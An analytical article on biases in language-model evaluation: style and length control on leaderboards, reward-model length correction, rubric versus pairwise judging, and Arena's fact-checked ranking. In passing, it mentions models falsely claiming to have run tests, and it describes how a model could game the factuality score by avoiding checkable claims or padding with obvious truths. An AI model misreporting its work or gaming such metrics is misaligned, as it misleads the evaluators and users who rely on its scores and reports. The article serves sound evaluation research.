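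The table also shows how much a weight can depend on the other variables in the regression. The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once length was included. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the formatting-only regression attributed to lists an effect that was mostly associated with length.

### Who moved in the ranking

| Model | Length only | Formatting only | All four | All four, hard prompts |
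|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 8 | 6 → 11 | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 15 | 6 → 15 | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 5 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 14 | 16 → 8 | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

Arena let models share a rank at the time, so some of these moves look larger or smaller than they were. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell the most, while both Claude models rose. ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version.

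LMSYS called length the dominant factor and the formatting effects "second order", but controlling for formatting alone moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone. A feature's weight measures the effect of one unit of that feature, but how far a model moves also depends on how much its answers differ from its opponents'. A model that formats much more or less than the others can therefore move a long way even if the weight on formatting is small. Controlling for formatting alone also captured some of the effect of length.

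### Showdown and loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard with style controls. Showdown's users chat with a model of their choice and occasionally get a second, anonymous answer from a different model to compare with the first. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

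Scale AI's regression includes a constant, which captures any general advantage of one side of the screen, and a term for the model the user was already talking to. To control for style, it also includes the differences between the two answers in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. People preferred answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load.

Here is how each control changed the rank of five models:

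| Model | No controls | Length only | Markdown only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. The Markdown control helped o3, whose answers often lacked formatting when Scale AI requested them through the API. This correction seems sensible, since the missing formatting may have been due more to the API than to the model.

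The loading-time control is harder to defend. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, which would be a bias. But models with extended thinking are slow because they reason before answering, and in Showdown they did better than their faster versions on difficult prompts. If that extra time improves an answer, controlling for loading time also removes some of the improvement from the model's score. Scale AI accepts that unmeasured factors could explain the preference for slow answers.

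### Arena's current defaults and the left slot

Arena still uses style control in 2026 and gives it as a reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, which is easy to extend with extra features. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes this extension, so anyone can fit the model with or without style control to Arena's published votes.

Arena's style-controlled ranking appears to be the default for text. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, called it the "default view" on 28 October 2026 and listed a top score of 1,528 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Arena showed 1,527 for the same model on 22 November, which suggests that both figures come from the same version of the ranking.

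In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search, because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made the change while it studied the difference, and as of 26 October 2026 its changelog listed no reversal. A model's positions on the text and search leaderboards therefore differ partly because Arena calculates them differently.

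In May 2026, Arena added corrections unrelated to style. When it began counting votes from direct chats that it had converted into battles, it found that voters favoured the model on the left. To correct for this, it added a regression term that applies only to these battles. If the term were 0.2, for example, the left model would win 55% of battles between equally strong models, and Arena would discount that advantage when estimating strengths. It didn't publish the value. A second term offsets the advantage of models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Both terms apply to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, so even the search ranking is no longer a plain Bradley-Terry fit.

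Correcting for the advantage of appearing on the left is much safer than style control. Being on the left can't make an answer better, so the correction can't take away credit for quality.

Arena also discards some votes before fitting the regression. In July 2025 it tightened two filters. One limits how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. The other removes conversations where users tried to find out which model they were talking to (fewer than 4%). Since September 2025 Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters don't correct for a preference for long answers that most voters share.

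### When the correction removes merit

LMSYS calls length a confounder, but Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, meaning a step on the path by which a model influences the vote. The second description fits better, because the model decides how much to write. In this diagram, each arrow means that one thing influences another:

```
            ┌───→ substance ───┐
            │         │        ↓
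   model ───┤         │       vote
            │         ↓        ↑
            └───→  length  ────┘
```

Answers can be longer because some models habitually write more or because there is more to explain. A style-controlled score is supposed to remove the model's effect on votes through length while keeping its effect through substance. To do so, the regression has to estimate correctly how length affects votes. But substance affects both length and votes, so it confounds that estimate, and the regression contains no measure of substance.

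Suppose raters care only about useful facts, not length. When Ash and Birch answer the same question, the longer answer usually has more useful facts, so it wins more often. The regression will then give length a positive weight, say 0.249, even though length didn't affect any votes. If Ash's answers are one unit longer on average because they cover more of each question, the correction wrongly lowers Ash's score by 43 points.

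The model strengths only partly separate quality from length. A model that is better on every prompt gets a higher strength, so its overall quality doesn't end up in the weight for length. But the same model can be thorough on one prompt and superficial on the next, and this variation still affects that weight. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better, and says that its analysis doesn't account for this.

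The correction can also be too weak. If models tend to ramble when they don't know the answer, their longer answers will be worse on average. The weight for length will then be too small, and padded answers will keep some of their advantage.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval aimed to make a model judge behave more like people, so better agreement with human votes was reasonable evidence for it. The same test can't validate Arena's style control, which deliberately moves the ranking away from human votes. Validating style control requires an outside measure, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with French votes and couldn't show that the adjusted ranking matched capability any better than the raw one.

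It is safer to estimate the weight from controlled pairs of answers that give the same facts at different lengths. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Suppose people choose the padded answer 52% of the time when it is one unit longer than the original. That implies a weight of 0.08, so the evaluator should subtract 14 points per unit instead of 43. The other 29 points would reflect what usually comes with length, including useful content. The padded pairs would need to cover the same kinds of prompts as the leaderboard, because people may mind padding more in a quick factual answer than in an essay.

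### Features and voters that an average leaves out

A regression can correct only for the features it includes. LMSYS's first four features did not include tone, so a cheerful model kept any votes it won through tone, except where tone correlated with length or formatting. Arena later tested tone and emojis as well, but it would be hard to list everything that makes an answer attractive. Controlling for more features could also remove more of the credit for real merit, since vocabulary and readability, for instance, may be part of what makes an explanation good.

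Even for the features the correction includes, a single weight can hide large differences between voters. If half of all voters chose the longer answer 69% of the time in an otherwise even contest, and the other half chose it 43% of the time, the average would be 56%, the same as the effect of one unit of length in LMSYS's results. A correction based on that average would be too small for voters who prefer long answers and in the wrong direction for those who prefer short ones.

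The weight voters give to length varies between settings, since length swayed the scientists on *SciArena* much less than it swayed the general public. It is less clear how much individual voters differ.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used an early set of Arena votes to compare individual users' rankings of models with the overall ranking. They calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted in at least 25 battles. The average rank correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings, but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which is no better than random order. They conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most people.

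The data don't support such a strong conclusion. Each user had an average of 59 different prompts, spread across 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely between users even if they all had the same preferences. The gap between the two methods also suggests that there were too few votes, because Elo limits how far one vote can move a rating, while in a standard Bradley-Terry fit a model that has won its only battle can go straight to the top. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is also more sensitive to chance.

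A simple check would be to split each user's votes in half and calculate a ranking from each half. If the two rankings match each other no better than they match the crowd's, a low correlation with the crowd is weak evidence of personal taste.

The researchers also used the topics and writing style of users' prompts to predict their rankings. The predictions had 35% less error than the average user's ranking for Elo, and 12% less for Bradley-Terry. This is some evidence of real differences between users, but the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the prediction method by how well it did on those same 18. They also measured only the style of the prompts, so the study doesn't show whether people who write tersely prefer short answers, which an evaluator would need to know to replace the single weight for length.

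### Correcting a reward model's scores

Reward models give each answer a score, so their bias is open to correction before anyone compares two answers. Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length:

score = quality + bias(length)

One correction estimates length bias from the average score of other answers of about the same length. For example, a reward model might score a 600-character answer 2.1 and an 1,800-character answer 2.9. If answers of around 600 characters average 1.0 and those of around 1,800 average 2.2, we would expect the longer answer to lead by 1.2. It leads by only 0.8, so the corrected difference is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the shorter answer wins. The preferred version replaces the simple average with a smooth curve, fitted so that answers of similar length count most.

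The method needs only scores and lengths, and it can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. AlpacaEval's regression also requires the model and instruction behind each answer, so it doesn't suit ordinary training data. But because Huang and colleagues' method ignores which model wrote each answer, it treats any rise in average scores with length as bias, even if scores rise partly because better models write longer answers. They explicitly assume that, on average, knowing the lengths of two answers doesn't help predict which is better. This assumption would remove the arrow from substance to length in the diagram above, because it implies that better models don't write more.

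On RewardBench, the best version of the method raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. A simple per-character penalty raised them by 2.18. Both gains are probably due partly to the benchmark, because Chen and colleagues found that its correct answers tend to be the shorter ones. Almost anything that weakens a preference for length will therefore raise scores on it.

Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the models on AlpacaEval. After the correction, six of the eight rankings agreed better with Arena's August 2024 ranking, which is based on human votes. The other two agreed less well, and agreement for one of them fell from 0.868 to 0.822. The correction made all eight less sensitive to requests for concise or detailed answers than AlpacaEval's length control did.

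The corrected scores also produced better results in training. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences from a reward model called FsfairX:

| Scores used for training | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length, in characters | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Scores with a penalty per character | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
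| Corrected scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

The simple length penalty did nearly as well, so most of the gain over the original scores came from discouraging length in any way. But the penalty is harder to set because reward models use different scales. A penalty that helped most models had almost no effect on one and made another's rankings much worse.

For cases where length does reflect quality, Huang and colleagues add a constant that lets the developer subtract only part of the estimated bias. The developer can't determine the constant from scores and lengths alone, but could use pairs of answers that differ only in padding to find the value at which the reward model no longer prefers the padded version but still prefers a longer answer with more useful facts.

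## Judging substance separately from overall preference

To subtract style from a vote, an evaluator has to know how much style influenced it, which can't be determined from votes alone. Evaluators can instead leave the overall vote unadjusted and measure substance directly, by asking raters about it or by checking the facts. Wu and Aji used an early version of this approach, with separate ratings for accuracy and other qualities.

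Votes are not meant to certify facts. *Search Arena* (2025), for example, treats a winning vote as a sign that the answer suited the user, not that it was correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a small fact-check of users' conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 50, twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors.

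### Scoring against a rubric

To make a rubric, an evaluator first writes down what a good answer to the prompt needs, ideally before seeing any answers, and gives each item a weight. For a question about a drug, the items might be the correct dose, the main interactions and a warning about driving. The rater then takes one answer at a time, goes through the list and awards a mark for each item. Some rubrics also deduct points for errors or irrelevant material. The total is

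score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

where each *s* is the mark on one criterion and each *w* is its weight. The evaluator averages the totals over many prompts to compare models. Anyone who doubts the result can look up which items an answer missed, which isn't possible with a bare vote.

A rubric can still reward polish. Suppose it has five equally weighted items: the correct dose, headings, good grammar, a friendly tone and brevity. An answer that lacks only headings and a friendly tone scores 3 out of 5, while one that gets only the dose wrong scores 4. If the dose carries 60% of the weight and the other items 10% each, the first answer scores 80% and the second 40%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a similar case, and another in which an answer gets credit three times for the same recommendation because three criteria overlap.

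Some rubrics are designed to reward polish. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a 100-point rubric for Korean essays that gives 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. Model-written essays got full marks in 70 of 72 ratings on one item, whether the register suited the genre. That weighting may be right for a writing test, but a ranking based on it would be a poor measure of accuracy.

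Even the numbers assigned to rubric levels can affect judges' scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers but kept the levels' descriptions, so a low number could mean a good answer. After conversion back to the original scale, the scores usually differed from the original ones more than they did when a judge repeated the original task.

### When an overall impression leaks into the criteria

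A rater who likes an answer may score it higher on every criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. A rater who has checked nothing could give a confident, well-laid-out answer a high mark for accuracy, and that mark would then reflect only the rater's overall preference.

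Marks on different criteria also rise and fall together because of real differences in quality, since a careful writer tends to be both accurate and clear. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate this effect from halo. Twelve model judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and a statistical model estimated each essay's quality and each judge's severity. Halo was the correlation that remained between a judge's marks on different criteria after accounting for both. Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved it. A comparison on the same scoring scheme found no credible evidence that the judges showed more halo than trained human raters, though they had at first seemed to show at least as much.

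*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects. This requires a separate request for each criterion, and the judge still reads the whole answer, including its polish, each time. An evaluator can go further by extracting the claims from the answer before anyone checks them.

Sunkavalli found a larger problem in how severely judges score. The judges' scores all correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Switching to a newer version of a judge model shifted scores by up to 133 points. Evaluators therefore can't compare models scored by different judges. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem.

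### Attorneys try both methods

*JudgmentBench* is the most direct test of the two methods on expert work. For each of its 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three quality levels. The prompts differed only in whether they set the level to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. This gave the researchers an intended ranking that didn't depend on either method. They deliberately kept the levels close. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one 69% of the time, and the good one over the intermediate one 67% of the time.

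Fifty-one attorneys, with a median of ten years in practice, judged the answers. For each task, an attorney either compared all three pairs of answers or scored the three answers against a rubric, but not both. Experts at the legal AI company Harvey wrote the rubrics, which had between 2 and 26 criteria per task. The study collected about 1,500 judgements of each kind.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
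|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, out of 30 | 29 | 17 |
| Tasks with excellent above good, out of 30 | 25 | 16 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate, out of 30 | 28 | 18 |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match with the intended order. The first four rows pool all the attorneys' judgements on each task, using a Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. Guessing would order each pair of levels correctly on about 15 of the 30 tasks.

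Pooling votes makes the gap between the methods look wider than it is for a single judgement. Each pair of levels got about 17 votes per task. If each vote is independent and right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. For an evaluator who collects only one judgement per pair, the relevant figures are 66.9% and 54.2%.

Pooling helped the rubrics much less because most of the criteria didn't separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate answers item by item, the two got equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. The criteria seemed relevant, since 67 of the 84 items in five sampled rubrics matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. But if an item gives points only for mentioning a clause, an answer that analyses the clause better gets no extra points.

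GPT-5.4's rubric scores failed in a different way. Its average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one from 37% to 83%. For the attorneys, the share rose only from 57% to 63%.

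### How much of the result was length

GPT-5.4 may have made more deductions from better answers because they were longer and gave it more to fault. Length is also the main problem with the whole experiment, because the higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A rater who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the attorneys did. The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 4.8, which matched that order in 89.0% of comparisons but only 46.5% of the time with rubrics.

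Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths. Twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the same excellent answer but a new version of the weaker one. The new version was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the old weaker answer had 600, the new one had about 1,400. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

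To divide up the original advantage, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else, in percentage points,

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

which gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. About 66% of the 20.3-point advantage therefore went with length. The estimate is rough, and the share left for everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

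At equal length, the excellent answer would win 57% of comparisons, not far above the 54.2% from rubric scoring. However, nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

Part of the length effect may reflect better answers rather than bias. A model that must write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add something useful, so the new versions could have been better as well as longer. Exceptions also matter in legal work, and they take words to explain. In the original votes, the size of the length gap made little difference, as the attorneys matched the intended order on 64.0% of the pairs closest in length and 65.7% of those furthest apart.

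Formatting probably differed less, because the prompts at all three levels gave the same instructions about titles, numbered sections and tables. Yang and colleagues still can't rule out that the quality settings affected style. They could predict the attorneys' choices to some extent from word count, readability and the number of headings and list items, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because these features include word count, the result doesn't show that formatting mattered.

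Attorneys with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or their idea of an excellent legal answer may differ from the one in the prompt. Either would be a reason not to treat the intended order as correct. The study shows that comparisons detect the difference between these levels faster and better than these rubrics do, but it is much weaker evidence that comparisons measure legal quality better.

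### Comparisons can magnify tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made nearly the opposite recommendation. They used four open models as judges, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge either compared two answers or scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, each prompt asked a question and set three format rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the rules, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges had to assess only the format, so the correct verdict was a tie. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both versions the same mark 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the two versions directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and were biased towards the rewritten versions.

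The researchers then made only the worse answer assertive. The two larger judges became much less accurate in comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke one or two of the three rules. Their accuracy with separate scores hardly changed.

On MT-Bench, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote answers that a judge had rejected, using three styles and under instructions not to change or correct the content. The judge then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the answers separately. The gap was similar for all three styles. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive also moved those models up the ranking, and they gained more when the judge compared answers than when it scored them separately.

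The MT-Bench flips are hard to interpret because there is no answer key, and because o3-mini is far more capable than some of the models whose answers it rewrote, such as Alpaca-13B. It may have made those answers clearer as well as more assertive, much as GPT-4o corrected typos when Reber and colleagues asked it to change something else. The format experiment is more convincing because a program had checked the answers. All four judges are now old, and Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models.

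These results are compatible with *JudgmentBench* if comparing answers makes raters more sensitive to any difference. The legal answers differed in both depth and length, and raters noticed the difference when they compared answers, while scores on most rubric items didn't show it. The format answers differed only in tone, and raters who compared them noticed that too. How easily raters can judge a criterion also matters. They can count paragraphs in a single answer, but it is hard to say how deep a legal analysis is without another to compare it with.

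An evaluator can therefore score answers separately on requirements they either meet or don't, and compare them on qualities that come in degrees, while checking for the effect of length. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods by giving raters a rubric to guide their comparison. Zarei and colleagues tested a similar procedure, in which a judge analyses each summary by criterion before comparing them.

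### Arena checks the facts

Arena's answer was to stop relying on voters for accuracy. On 14 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena describes the procedure as follows:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. A claim about the US president's age qualifies, but a claim that the president is doing a good job does not.
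3. Search agents, which are models that look things up, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already verified.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer.
5. It turns the gap between the two averages into a result between 0 and 1.

If *t*ᴬ and *t*ᴮ are the averages for answers A and B, the result for A has the form

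*y* = logistic((*t*ᴬ − *t*ᴮ) / τ)

The constant τ determines how decisive a given gap is. Arena chooses it so that these results vary as much as the votes do. Since a vote is usually an outright win or loss, τ has to be small enough that a modest gap in accuracy counts as a nearly complete win.

Arena then looks for the strengths that minimise

(1 − *w*) × vote loss + *w* × factuality loss + a small penalty on extreme strengths

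Both losses are the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, but the second uses *y* instead of the vote. The default weight *w* is 25%, and users can't change it.

Suppose Ash and Birch are the only models, each loss is an average over its own battles, and we ignore the small penalty. If Ash wins 60% of the votes but averages only 0.40 on factuality, the fitted win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%. Ash's lead shrinks from 70 points to 35, and Ash would lose it only if its factuality average fell below 0.20. But if Ash had won just 51% of the votes, the split between the top two models in late November, it would lose the lead with any average below 0.47. A weight of 25% can therefore easily reorder the top models, but is less likely to reorder models that are far apart.

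At launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Text answers averaged five claims each, and 87% of those claims were true, leaving roughly two false claims for every three answers. Search answers were slightly more accurate, at 89%, but averaged nearly ten claims each, so they contained more false claims on average.

As the factuality weight increased, OpenAI's models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality and concluded that the two are largely separate signals.

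The ranking began as an optional setting on the text and search leaderboards. Arena's leaderboard changelog lists no change to its optional status up to 26 October 2026.

### Answers without checkable claims

In about 24% of the text battles Arena checked, neither answer contained a checkable claim. Someone who asks for a poem or a word of encouragement may get an excellent answer with nothing to verify. Arena handles the possible cases like this:

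| Checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers have some | The answers' average truth probabilities decide |
| Only one answer has some, and they are true overall | Tie |
| Only one answer has some, and they are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither answer has any | The battle counts only as a vote |

A model that never makes a checkable claim ties with accurate answers on factuality and beats inaccurate ones. Arena relies on users' votes to penalise such a model, since users rarely like uninformative answers.

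The rule may still favour evasion in closer cases. Suppose τ is 0.05, a figure invented for illustration, and the opponent's claims average 0.90. A model whose claims would average 0.85 scores logistic(−1), or 0.27, on this measure if it makes them, but 0.50 if it avoids checkable claims. Whether it gains overall by avoiding them depends on how many votes the vaguer answer loses.

### What an average rewards

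Suppose one answer makes ten checkable claims with an average truth probability of 0.90, and a second makes three with an average of 0.97. We expect about nine true claims and one false one in the first answer, and about 2.9 true claims and 0.1 false ones in the second. With τ at 0.05, the second answer wins on factuality by 0.80 to 0.20, although the first contains about three times as many true claims.

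The average rewards a low rate of error, not the amount of correct information. To decide which answer is more useful, we need to know how costly errors are. If each true claim is worth one unit and each false claim costs *c* units, the answers are equally good when

9 − *c* = 2.91 − 0.09*c*

or when *c* is about 6.7. For a list of restaurants, a wrong entry costs little, and the longer answer is better. For drug interactions, one false reassurance could easily outweigh six true statements.

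Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares an informative answer that is 90% true with a sparse one that is 100% true. It says people would prefer the sparse answer only when the stakes are extremely high, and it calls the fact-checking "very pedantic". For these reasons, Arena sets the weight on factuality below 100%. But it uses the same weight for every prompt, which is probably too low for medical questions and too high for questions about restaurants.

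Averages can also reward padding. If the first answer added 24 obvious truths, such as that Paris is in France, its average would rise to (9 + 24) / 34, or just over 0.97, and it would narrowly win on factuality despite still containing the false claim. Some voters would also prefer it for being longer. Counting false claims as well as averaging would show that the error was still there. Weighting claims by importance would also help, because a simple average counts a wrong dose no more than a wrong publication date.

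Using an average may also explain part of the weak correlation with preference. Voters tend to like thorough answers, but every extra claim that is less certain than the rest lowers the average. We therefore can't conclude from the weak correlation that voters don't care about errors.

### Is style part of quality?

Arena argues that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well. Its main worry is that an attractive answer will hide errors. Style control discounts length and formatting whether or not an answer contains errors, while the factuality ranking targets the errors themselves. The factuality ranking seems better for a model that writes well and gets its facts right, because the model keeps the votes it won by being clear.

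However, a polished answer can also distract readers from weak reasoning, missing information or bad advice, which the factuality check doesn't cover. Arena acknowledges that the check also excludes false statements about the conversation itself, such as a claim to have run tests when none were run. Two models with equally accurate claims can still score differently because of padding or cheerfulness, since votes keep 75% of the weight.

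Citations are a harder case for Arena's argument because they look like evidence. *SciArena* reports that its scientist voters preferred citations that supported the claims beside them, whereas Search Arena users favoured answers with more citations, whether or not those citations supported anything. Arena's procedure checks whether a claim is true, not whether the cited page supports it, so a true claim with an irrelevant link would pass and could still win votes because of the link.

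The web is also an imperfect standard for checking facts. The fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources sometimes repeat. A search agent could find such a figure in several places and rate it as true, in which case a model that had learned the correct figure would lose the comparison.

Arena could use its checked battles to measure how often style hides errors. It could take pairs in which only one answer contains a clear error and see whether voters choose the one with the error more often when it is longer or better formatted than its rival. If they do so even when the two answers are equally complete, style is leading them to choose less accurate answers.
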